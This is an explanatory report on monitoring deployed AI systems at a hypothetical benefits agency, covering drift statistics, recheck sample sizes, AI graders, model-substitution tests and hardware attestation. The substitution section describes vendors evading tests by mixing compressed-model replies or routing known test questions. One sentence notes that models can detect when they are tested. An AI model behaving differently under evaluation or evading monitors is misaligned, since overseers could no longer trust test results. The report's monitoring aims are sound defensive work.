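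In the last case, which Dolin and colleagues call concept drift, the inputs look the same but the right answers have changed. No statistic calculated from the assistant's inputs and outputs could reveal this. The agency can at least keep a calendar of rule changes and recheck some claims after each change.

A system's input data can drift without a loss of accuracy. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) found an example in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They ran a disease classifier on 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. A drift detector that used the images and the classifier's outputs detected the first wave after some delay, while the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed.

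In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) changed the internal numbers that two X-ray classifiers calculate for each image, but only in ways that the classifiers' final layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same. A monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs raised none. When they degraded the images, for example with blur or noise, the internal monitor raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output monitor 52%. The internal monitor was more sensitive but not more useful, because the average change in the output probabilities better predicted how much the classifiers' probability estimates had worsened. Both classifiers had failed the study's quality check on this data, so the alarm rates may not carry over to better models.

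Input monitoring is still worth having because it can reveal a fault very quickly. When the benefits agency's database team renamed the household income field, the share of income lookups that came back empty would have jumped. A simple count of empty results would have shown this the next morning, months before the overpayment was discovered.

### Scoring a shift

A common measure of drift is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the shares of cases in each category at two times. If *a* is a category's share in the baseline and *b* its recent share, then

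PSI = sum over all categories of (*a* − *b*) · ln(*a* / *b*)

Suppose 50% of claims at launch are for housing, 30% for disability and 20% for childcare. A year later the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The disability share hasn't changed, so it adds nothing, and the index is

(0.5 − 0.4) · ln(0.5 / 0.4) + (0.2 − 0.3) · ln(0.2 / 0.3) = 0.022 + 0.041 ≈ 0.06

By convention, values under 0.1 count as stable and values over 0.25 as a major shift. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, which offers guidance to smaller medical AI companies, gives an alert at 0.25 as an example. These levels have no fixed relation to harm. If the assistant gets 1% of housing claims, 2% of disability claims and 6% of childcare claims wrong, this "stable" shift raises its overall error rate from 2.3% to 2.8%, which adds 50 wrong recommendations a day.

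The index is also surprisingly insensitive to changes in outputs. A jump in the referral rate from 20% to 35% sends 1,500 more claims a day to the officers' queue, yet raises the index to only 0.12. An alarm set at 0.25 would not go off until the rate reached about 43%. An agency that watches a single rate would do better to set the threshold on the rate itself.

Small samples cause the opposite problem. With ten categories and only 100 recent claims, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09 even if nothing has changed. A category with no recent claims makes the formula divide by zero, so analysts merge small categories or add a small number to each.

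Photographs and free text don't come in neat categories, so an analyst can use another model to turn each item into a list of numbers, then test whether the old and new lists plausibly come from the same source. Such tests need a lot of data. Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients in a set of X-rays. With 4,000 images in each set, their method detected an increase of 40%, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A small office might need months to collect enough claims for such a test.

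### When correct answers are late or missing

Overpayment checks can reveal mistakes six months after they were made. Appeals arrive sooner, but they come mostly from claimants who lost money or waited too long, and almost nobody appeals when a claim is wrongly approved. Neither source gives the agency an error rate for all claims. The agency can estimate that rate by rechecking a random sample, because every claim has the same chance of being selected.

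Random rechecks matter even more when no person reviews each case. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers tools that would report normal X-rays in the UK without a radiologist. Hospitals usually find mistakes by auditing discrepancies between readers, which they can't do if no radiologist reads the image. The paper suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the images the AI labelled normal. The benefits agency would need the same arrangement if it let the assistant approve claims alone.

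The rate at which officers agree with the assistant is no substitute for rechecks, even though the case system already holds that figure, because agreement can rise without any improvement in the assistant. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray products at two trusts of the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement was stable at one trust and rose at the other, although neither vendor updated its model and the researchers had picked the X-rays at random. They suggest that the readers had begun to trust the AI too readily (automation bias), but there were only four readers at each trust, and they may simply have got used to the task. Whatever the cause, an agency that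 measured accuracy by agreement would have recorded an improvement at the second trust. Officers who recheck claims should therefore decide them without seeing the assistant's recommendation.

Short retention periods can leave gaps in the evidence. In the same study, the monitoring platform kept its raw data for 30 days, and the researchers extracted one trust's data too late, so they could report on inputs and AI outputs for only one of the two trusts.

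An operator who has no correct answers to compare against can still ask a system the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on a language model that answers questions about sepsis cases at a San Diego hospital. Across 3,766 logged calls, repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was almost perfect for facts that staff write down explicitly, such as pregnancy, but answers on whether a patient had already left hospital conflicted at least once for 36.6% of patients. Two conflicting answers can't both be right, so the test finds some errors with little effort, but it misses any error that the model repeats every time.

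Sometimes a later document about the same case can substitute for ground truth. In *Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring*, a language model read radiologists' reports, and researchers compared its findings with those of a deployed detector of blood clots in the lungs. If the detector's specificity, the share of clot-free scans that it correctly passed, fell by 2–3%, disagreements doubled or tripled, which was detectable within about three weeks. The abstract appears on the website of Aidoc, which sells radiology AI and so has an interest in the result. Test cases with known answers, sent to the model from outside, avoid the wait for a later document, but they are not real claims.

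### How many claims officers must recheck

Suppose the assistant's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of noticing this with an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of claims that officers must check in each of the two periods is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.02 · 0.98 + 0.04 · 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The rest of the numerator measures how much error counts vary by luck. The denominator is the square of the change the agency wants to detect, so the number of claims needed rises quickly as that change gets smaller. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 claims in each period.

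At 15 minutes a claim, 1,140 rechecks take 285 hours. Officers who recheck 40 claims a day would need 29 days, during which the doubled error rate would produce about 5,800 additional wrong recommendations. The test would still miss the doubling one time in five. An agency that rechecks only 50 claims a month and finds no problem has very little evidence that the error rate hasn't doubled.

### Why testing every day causes false alarms

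An agency would rather not wait 29 days, so it may be inclined to test daily. If nothing is wrong and each day's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

assuming that the tests are independent. Staff who investigate a false alarm most months will probably stop taking alarms seriously. Rao and colleagues list the best cadence for monitoring as an open question, and false alarms are part of what makes it difficult.

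The simplest correction is to make each test stricter. Thirty tests at the 0.17% level have a combined false-alarm rate of at most 5%. But Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) note in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that this correction is too cautious when the tests reuse much of the same data. They instead use sequential tests, which accumulate evidence as it arrives and control the false-alarm rate however often someone checks the result.

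A simple sequential test for the claims assistant keeps a running score that starts at 1. The test asks whether the error rate is 4% rather than 2%:

- Each wrong recommendation multiplies the score by 0.04 / 0.02 = 2.
- Each correct one multiplies it by 0.96 / 0.98, or about 0.98.
- The agency raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

Each error doubles the score, and about 34 correct recommendations in a row halve it. If the true error rate is 2%, the expected score stays at 1, since 0.02 · 2 + 0.98 · (0.96 / 0.98) = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. Officers can check the score after every claim for years without raising that chance.

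If the error rate is 4% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 400 claims on average. This is far fewer than 1,140, mainly because the calculation treats the 2% baseline as known. The difference is smaller if the agency has to estimate the baseline. Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests are more general than this one because they work with any black-box model, accept correct answers that arrive late, and remain valid if the claims keep changing.

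Sequential tests can be slow to detect a fault that begins late. After months without trouble, the score is close to zero and has to climb back up before the test raises an alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also controls false alarms, but it tests the average risk since monitoring began. If the assistant's risk was 2% for 300 days and then 4% for 30, that average would be only 2.2%.

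The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this because its score cannot fall below its starting value. But the lifelong guarantee no longer holds, because a chart that keeps returning to its starting point will eventually give a false alarm. Luis and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 runs of a stable system and set the alarm level so that about 5% of the runs crossed it. They also adjusted the expected rate of findings for patients' age and sex, so that an influx of older patients would not look like a fault in the AI. The benefits agency could adjust for the type of claim in the same way.

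### Using an AI model as the grader

Officers can recheck 40 claims a day, but a second language model can grade all 10,000. Developers often call this approach "LLM-as-a-judge". The grader makes mistakes too, and when real errors are rare, most of its flags can be false.

Two numbers describe the grader. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong recommendations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct ones that it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out how they determine the flag rate:

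flag rate = sensitivity · true rate + (1 − specificity) · (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and it flags 4.5% of claims. The corrected error rate is (0.045 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.77, or just under 2%. Of 10,000 claims, about 195 have a wrong recommendation. The grader flags 156 of those, along with 294 correct ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are false. If an agency reported the raw flag rate as its error rate, the figure would be more than twice the corrected one. If it reversed every flagged recommendation, it would create more mistakes than it fixed.

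The correction is very sensitive to the grader's specificity. The same flag rate implies a true error rate of 0.7% if the specificity is really 0.96, and 3.2% if it is 0.98. Officers would have to label about 1,100 claims that the assistant got right to know the specificity to within one percentage point, so the grader does not remove the need for human checking. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the corrected rate with a confidence interval and choosing the mix of human-labelled cases to shorten that interval.

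Studies often use much smaller samples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and estimated the model's specificity from 94 pairs, of which the model judged 91 correctly. Three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-flag rate from about 1% to 9%. The study included this uncertainty in its final intervals by recalculating the result 10,000 times with resampled data. It also set the corrected rate to zero whenever the flag rate was below the model's estimated false-flag rate, because the formula would otherwise give a negative number.

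A grader's accuracy can also depend on the material. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. The grader's error rate was 2.3% on one catalogue, 7.5% on another and 21.8% on a third. On the first, there were only three human-labelled examples for estimating specificity, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Similarly, a grader that officers have calibrated on housing claims could be much less accurate on disability claims. The agency should also recalibrate the grader whenever a vendor updates the underlying model. Otherwise, the agency could mistake a change in the grader for a change in the assistant.

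*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the human checks and uses the grader only to adjust them:

estimate = human error rate in the checked sample + λ · (flag rate on all claims − flag rate in the checked sample)

Suppose officers find errors in 2.5% of 1,000 random claims. The grader flags 5.0% of that sample but only 4.5% of all claims, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average. With λ at 0.35, the estimate falls to 2.3%. The analyst chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a useless grader gets a λ near zero and does little harm. With the sensitivity and specificity above, the benefit is moderate, and 1,000 human checks with the grader are about as informative as 1,370 without it. For an agency that already rechecks a random sample, this seems the safer of the two methods.

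No formula can correct a flag rate if the grader's findings never reach the alarm. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined the grader that their company had built into an ordering agent for food and drink brands. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the system's automatic quality gate reported none. The grader had often recorded such problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the order or its confirmation, but its form had only three categories, and it filed 113 of those notes under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the grader's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. A flag rate of zero from such a gate gives no information about the true rate. The conversations were generated for testing, and the study covers a single product, but an agency can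 easily check for the same fault by planting known errors and seeing whether an alarm goes off.

### Failures hidden by averages

An overall error rate can stay at about 2% while the service gets much worse for some claimants. Suppose 5% of claimants write in a minority language, and a model update raises their error rate from 2% to 10% while lowering everyone else's from 2% to 1.6%. The overall rate is still about 2%, but 50 of the group's 500 daily claims now get a wrong recommendation.

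A random sample of 1,140 claims would contain only about 57 from this group. Noticing a rise from 2% to 10% takes about 140 claims from the group in each period, so officers should sample it separately. Otherwise, they would have to recheck about 2,800 random claims in each period to find 140 from the group.

Noori and colleagues found a gap like this in a commercial model that Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, uses to predict which patients will miss their appointments. They compared 2.9 million predictions for 791,319 patients, logged over eight months, with actual attendance. The model's overall AUROC was 0.646, which is not very good. It predicted too many missed appointments for most of the day but too few in the evening, when it predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of appointments and they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of the records, so this error had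 almost no effect on the average. The hospital learns within hours whether a patient came, whereas a benefits agency would have to pay for rechecks to make the same comparison.

Grouping data can also hide a shift from automatic detectors. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals to simulate running a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Their detector did not need to know which patients had died. It did not react when two hospitals upgraded a blood test for heart damage, but it did when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other tests. After one of those changes, the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The detector found no shift for the COVID-19 period as a whole, but it found one in April 2020 when the researchers divided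 the data into 14-day windows.

Checking more groups over shorter periods brings back the problem of false alarms. With 20 groups, a single round of independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Results for small groups also swing widely by chance. At an intensive care unit in Bern, Noori and colleagues tracked the difference in accuracy between men and women for a model that warns of organ failure. The difference grew enough to cross a CUSUM warning level, then shrank. Only 64 of the 212 patients were women, about ten per 18-day window, and the researchers concluded that small numbers were the likely reason. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that limit the share of false alarms across many simultaneous tests. An agency can also reduce false alarms by choosing in advance the few groups it has most reason to worry about.

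### Finding the cause

An alarm shows that something has changed, but usually not what. Stanford Health Care therefore assigns each measure a review date, a responsible person and a follow-up action, according to *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025). The follow-up often begins outside the AI system. In mid-2023, monitoring at Clalit, an Israeli health provider, detected a shift in one blood value used in a model of hospital admissions. According to Noori and colleagues, investigators traced the shift to a testing kit that Clalit had introduced in March.

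A simulation then showed that, after 18 months, the new kit would have changed the predicted risk by more than one percentage point for only about 1% of patients. Clalit's alarm had detected a real shift, but the harm was small because that blood value had little weight in the model. The same shift in a more important input could have been serious.

Some faults never set off an alarm because they have been present since launch. Noori and colleagues sorted the Bern model's logged predictions by the age of each patient's latest laboratory results. Predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the results aged from under 2 hours to over 22, even among patients who got worse within the next eight hours. A doctor could have taken the falling score as a sign of recovery when the data were just old. The developers had looked for this effect before launch and found it minor, but they had left out the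 moments when measurements were missing.

The claims assistant would have a fault of the same kind if it had counted missing household income as zero from the start. Its error rate would not rise above the baseline, because the baseline would already include those errors. To find them, someone would have to compare the error rate for claims with an empty income lookup to the rate for all other claims.

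## Can an agency check a model that it reaches only from outside?

An agency that reaches a model only from outside can cheaply check whether the model still behaves as it did before, but it can't prove which model is running unless the vendor cooperates. At the hypothetical benefits agency, the vendors hold the model's weights (the billions of numbers it learned in training) and the software that runs it, and they decide when to update the model. The agency can only send text and read the replies, so it is limited to black-box tests, which rely on inputs and outputs alone.

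An agency can test a model by comparing its answers with last month's, or with those of a copy that the agency trusts, but the test can show only that the answers differ, not why. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, note that a difference could come from another model, an added document search, a new tool or some other change in the serving software. If the model passes, the result applies only to the questions the agency asked and the time it asked them.

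### A private question set on a schedule

The agency could take 200 claims that officers have already settled, change the personal details and send them every week by the same route as live claims. It would compare each week's error rate with the rate from the week it accepted the system. Since the test claims stay the same, a rise can't come from a different mix of claimants. The agency would have to update the correct answers whenever the benefit rules change.

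The agency needs to run each claim several times. Suppose the assistant recommends "approve" for a borderline claim 70% of the time. If the agency asks once in March and once in April, the two answers will differ 42% of the time even if nothing has changed. If it asks 50 times in each month, it can estimate each month's approval share to within about 13 percentage points. But the agency learns nothing about disability claims from running one housing claim 50 times, so it also needs to test different kinds of claims.

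An agency could not check a model by comparing its replies word for word. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly affects rounding in the calculations. In *MarginGate* (2026), changing the batch size altered between 0.32% and 0.59% of tokens from two small Llama models. At a rate of 0.5%, a 200-token explanation has a 63% chance of differing somewhere from its earlier wording. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models at temperature zero, and the outputs never matched exactly.

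The vendor should not see the test questions in advance. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest vendor could send well-known test questions to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. An honest vendor can also spoil the test if its engineers tune the system on questions they have seen. Each question stops being secret once the agency sends it, because it passes through the vendor's computers. The agency can mix the test claims with live ones and replace some of them each month, while keeping a core set for comparison over time. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they behave in use.

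### How another model can end up behind the same name

Model substitution means that a vendor serves a different model from the one it advertises. The substitute may be a smaller model, a newer version or a compressed copy. Compression usually means quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits each but only 35 GB at 4 bits, so it runs on fewer chips. A vendor may substitute a model to save money, may send some requests to a fallback model at busy times, or may serve the wrong model because a server is misconfigured.

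The first systematic evidence came from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. In summer 2024, they tested 31 endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve models) that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock and the AI company Perplexity had the most of these endpoints.

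*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four were in models whose weights are public. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, while Microsoft Azure's four had two. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. An agency is better placed if its contract requires notice of model changes. The US government has sought such a requirement, along with a right to run automated assessments.

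The most alarming figures on model substitution come from tests of unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 of their endpoints, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. What the resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the model from Google directly. Agencies that buy from a developer or an authorised cloud host are in a different market, so these figures show how bad substitution can be but not how likely those agencies are to encounter it.

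### Statistical tests for a changed model

Every test needs something to compare the endpoint with. The agency can run its own copy of the model if the weights are public. Otherwise, it can use the developer's own service or the same endpoint at an earlier date. An earlier date is often the better choice for a model on a cloud host, because copies can differ even when no one has substituted another model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared 15 pairs of providers offering the same model, and their test flagged 14. They attribute this to differences in compression and low-level software. But an agency that compares an endpoint only with its own earlier outputs can't detect a substitute that was there from the first day.

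Gao and colleagues' test compares free text in four steps:

1. Send 25 prompts to the endpoint and to the trusted copy, about ten times each.
2. Score each pair of replies to the same prompt by the share of positions where they match.
3. Calculate a distance: the average match within the endpoint's replies, plus the average match within the copy's, minus twice the average match between the two groups.
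4. Shuffle the replies between the groups many times to see how large a distance chance alone produces.

If two replies from the same source match at 30% of positions and two replies from different sources match at 24%, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 · 0.24 = 0.12. The distance should be close to zero if both sources run the same model.

Cai and colleagues showed how a vendor could evade this test by mixing replies from a compressed model with those of the full one. When a fifth of the replies came from the compressed model, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, its normal rate of false alarms. They also tried classifiers that identify models by writing style. In earlier work these had identified different models with about 98% accuracy, but they did no better than chance at telling full models from compressed ones.

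Compression did not always lower scores much. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test at full size and 77.8% compressed. Such a substitute may give an agency grounds for a contractual complaint without making its service worse, and the agency can check whether the service is worse only by running its own set of test claims.

Newer tests use shorter answers. Miao and colleagues ask a model to pick from a list of numbers, letters or colours, because each model picks some options more often than others. Suppose the advertised model chose the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 stored replies, and the endpoint chooses it in 17 of 50. If the two were the same model, a difference this large would occur less than once in 3,000 tries. The researchers combine the results of five prompts so that one clear difference can outweigh four uninformative ones.

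The test is sensitive to settings, however. Large changes to the instructions, such as adding a persona, caused it to flag GPT-6 Sol in every run even though the model was the same. A new version of the integrator's instructions could therefore look like a new model.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing models on obscure facts. A model may consistently answer that a little-known bridge opened in 1911 when it opened in 1913, and other models are unlikely to make the same mistake. The questions look ordinary, and the auditor can generate new ones in private. In trials with six configurations, the test caught all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 checks of the right model. In a field test of resold models on six platforms, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints.

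A test that isn't affected by changes in settings may also fail to detect compression. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes this objection to fingerprinting methods in general and offers a test designed to detect compressed models. But that test requires a local copy of the reference model, which an agency can't get if the weights are secret.

Substitution of only some requests is harder to find. Zhang, Zhang and Qin ask for random numbers or strings and count the replies that look untypical of the advertised model. Suppose 5% of its own replies look untypical and 60% of the substitute's do. If the vendor sends 30% of requests to the substitute, the overall share is 0.7 · 5% + 0.3 · 60% = 21.5%. An auditor who observes 21.5% can reverse the calculation, much as the Rogan–Gladen correction does for an AI grader:

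(0.215 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.30

For pairs of models that the method could distinguish well enough, it detected a 30% share 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of checks.

An agency that only wants to know when something changes can use a much cheaper method. At temperature zero, a model usually begins its reply to a given prompt with the same word every time. For a few prompts, two first words are almost equally likely, and a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, find such prompts by sending one-token inputs three times each and keeping those that get different answers. They found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints. Each later check sends five of these prompts three times. With a perfect tie, three replies to one prompt agree by chance 25% of the time, but the replies agree on all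 five prompts only 0.1% of the time.

Researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The public changelog of Together AI, a model host, confirmed one of these changes. In January 2026, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

The 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues used the probabilities that some vendors return with each token, which carry more information than the token alone. The method can detect a single step of further training, but only 23% of the endpoints the team reached returned these probabilities.

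| Test | Data for one check | Reported cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 25 prompts, about 10 replies each | Under $1 per check | 77% median chance of noticing a compressed or watermarked model |
| Miao and colleagues | 5 prompts, 50 replies each | $0.003 to $0.048 per check | Over 99.5% correct decisions for each of four advertised models |
| Fang and colleagues | Private factual questions, up to ten per request | About $0.67 per check of GPT-6 Astra | Caught all 155 substitutions by models in the same or a lower price tier, with no false alarm in 16 checks |
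| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | 5 prompts, 3 one-word replies each | About $2.20 a year for hourly checks | AUROC of 0.90 on deliberately altered models |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | One token an hour, with probabilities | $0.14 a year | AUROC of 0.92 on deliberately altered models |

The results are not directly comparable because the researchers used different models and different kinds of change, but cost is clearly not the obstacle. The benefits agency could run one of the cheap change detectors every hour, and send its test claims every week and whenever the detector raises an alarm. Many of the detected changes would be harmless, and the agency could use the test claims to find the ones that matter.

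### The faults that degraded Claude in 2025

Three faults at Anthropic show what can go wrong when a vendor doesn't intend any substitution. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes them in unusual detail:

- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread its traffic made this worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
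- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English got Thai characters in the middle of the reply.
- **A compiler bug.** Code deployed in late August exposed a hidden bug in the software that translates the model's calculations for Google's chips. The model sometimes dropped the most probable next token altogether.

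Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from ordinary complaints. The faults overlapped and affected platforms at different rates, so some users had serious problems while others noticed nothing. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

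Anthropic's own checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. The evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the final answer right. Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them to that day's traffic change.

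Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't examine many of the bad replies they needed to reproduce the bugs. A government customer would probably want stricter limits, which makes its own records more important. If the benefits agency keeps the prompts and replies, it can pick out the bad ones and decide which to share.

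Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident record on its status page, reported that the company had identified the causes on 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began. The record declared the incident resolved on 17 September and linked to the postmortem, which said the routing fix was still being rolled out to Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock customers had been less affected, with 0.18% of requests misrouted at the peak, but they waited longer for the fix.

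Black-box tests would probably have missed the routing fault in its early weeks too. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a check of 250 requests would have included about two of them, and their answers might still have been correct. At 16%, it would have included about 40. In simulations, Fang and colleagues' test detected substitution reliably once the substituted share reached about 15%, a level the routing fault reached only around its peak. The Thai characters would have been easier to find, because a simple rule can count unexpected characters in every live reply with very little computation. Anthropic has since added such a test to its release process.

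Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, got a version with altered system instructions. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A test that checks only which model is running could miss such a change.

### Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof

An agency can get much stronger evidence of which model ran if the vendor helps. One method uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that the machine's operator can't secretly alter. The hardware hashes the software and weights loaded into it and signs the hash with a key from the chip's manufacturer. The agency checks the signature on this statement, called an attestation, and compares the hash with that of the version it tested. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, so the developer can keep them secret.

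Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a model with 8 billion weights on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, the protected system produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to start a reply. With a single request, it produced 15% fewer tokens per second. These figures are from 2025, and the largest models run on tens of chips or more, so the slowdown for a leading model could be quite different.

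The agency would also have to trust the manufacturer and get reliable hashes for all the serving software. Even then, a valid attestation doesn't mean that the system works well. Attestation would probably not have revealed Anthropic's compiler bug, because the right model was running on software that the company had chosen to install. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which concerns cryptographic proofs, also distinguishes a model's identity from its quality, since evidence of one does not establish the other.

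A zero-knowledge proof lets a vendor show mathematically that an output came from a particular set of weights without revealing them. It doesn't require trust in a chip maker, but it takes far more computing. Chauvin and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights. If each proof took five minutes, the benefits agency's 10,000 daily requests would require about 35 machines running around the clock.

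Proving the calculations for only a random sample of requests would take much less computation. If a vendor used the wrong model for 1% of requests, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The vendor must commit to its calculations before it learns which requests the agency will pick, or it could cheat on all the others. *Seal, Then Sample* also samples within a single request, proving only some of the model's layers, for models of up to 70 billion weights, though the unchecked layers can still contain errors.

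Lighter methods do not provide mathematical proof. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes TOPLOC, which uses a compact hash of the model's intermediate calculations to detect a changed model, precision or prompt. *DiFR* (2025) has the vendor and a checker use the same random seed, the starting value for the randomness in picking tokens. A trusted copy of the model should then pick almost the same tokens, so the checker can use the vendor's output as evidence. The method distinguished 4-bit compressed models from full ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens, without adding overhead for the vendor. Because the check requires a trusted copy, a developer with secret weights would have to run the check itself or give the weights to a body that the agency trusts, such as a national testing institute.

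## Who can see what when a system is split between agency and vendors?

What each party can see depends mainly on whose computers run the model. The company that runs it can usually read every request, while a developer that only delivered the model may see nothing afterwards. The agency is often the only party that learns how a case turned out.

Governments run AI models in four main arrangements. In a vendor-hosted service, the model runs on the developer's computers alongside other customers' work. The hypothetical benefits agency's claims assistant would send every claim to those computers. In a government cloud region, a cloud host runs the model in data centres reserved for government customers, and the developer may have no role after delivery. An isolated network, such as a classified one, has no link to the internet, and the agency or a cleared contractor installs the model on it.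 A field device, such as a border officer's handheld or a drone, carries a small model that works without a connection.

The table shows the usual position in each case, although a contract can widen or narrow it.

| | Vendor-hosted service | Government cloud region | Isolated network | Field device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Agency, integrator, developer | Agency, integrator, cloud host; developer only if the contract allows it | Agency and cleared contractors | The user, and the agency once the device uploads its logs |
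| Exact model version | Developer; the others see the name it reports | Cloud host and developer | Whoever installed the model | Whoever last updated the device |
| Tool calls | Agency, integrator, developer | Agency, integrator, cloud host | Agency and cleared contractors | The user, and later the agency |
| Safety-filter results | Developer, and others if it shares them | Whoever runs the filter, often the cloud host | Agency or contractor, if the filter keeps a record | Possibly nobody, if the device has no filter |
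| Real-world outcomes | Agency | Agency | Agency | Agency, if someone reports back |
| Power to change or stop the model | Developer, at any time | Cloud host | Agency or contractor | Whoever holds the device or sends its next update |

Tool calls appear in the same traffic as prompts because a language model writes each tool request as part of its output, and the tool's result is added to the next prompt. A developer that hosts the claims assistant's model could therefore see that an income lookup came back empty, but not that the agency's database team had renamed the field the night before.

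The agency gains control as it moves from a vendor-hosted service to an isolated network, but the people who know the model best lose the ability to observe it. On an isolated network, the model doesn't change until someone installs another, so nobody can reroute requests overnight as Google did with Gemini 3.5 Flash. But if the developer finds a fault in its serving software, it can't check whether the installed copy has the same fault or send a fix directly.

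Field devices can also end up running different versions of a model. If 50 of 1,000 handhelds miss an update, the agency is running two models under one name, and any average it calculates will mix results from both. Each device therefore has to log its own model version.

### Subcontracts and personal accounts

The benefits agency has a contract with the integrator. The integrator buys computing from a cloud host, and the cloud host licenses the model from its developer. The agency can normally demand records only from the integrator, and the integrator can hand over only what its own suppliers have agreed to give it.

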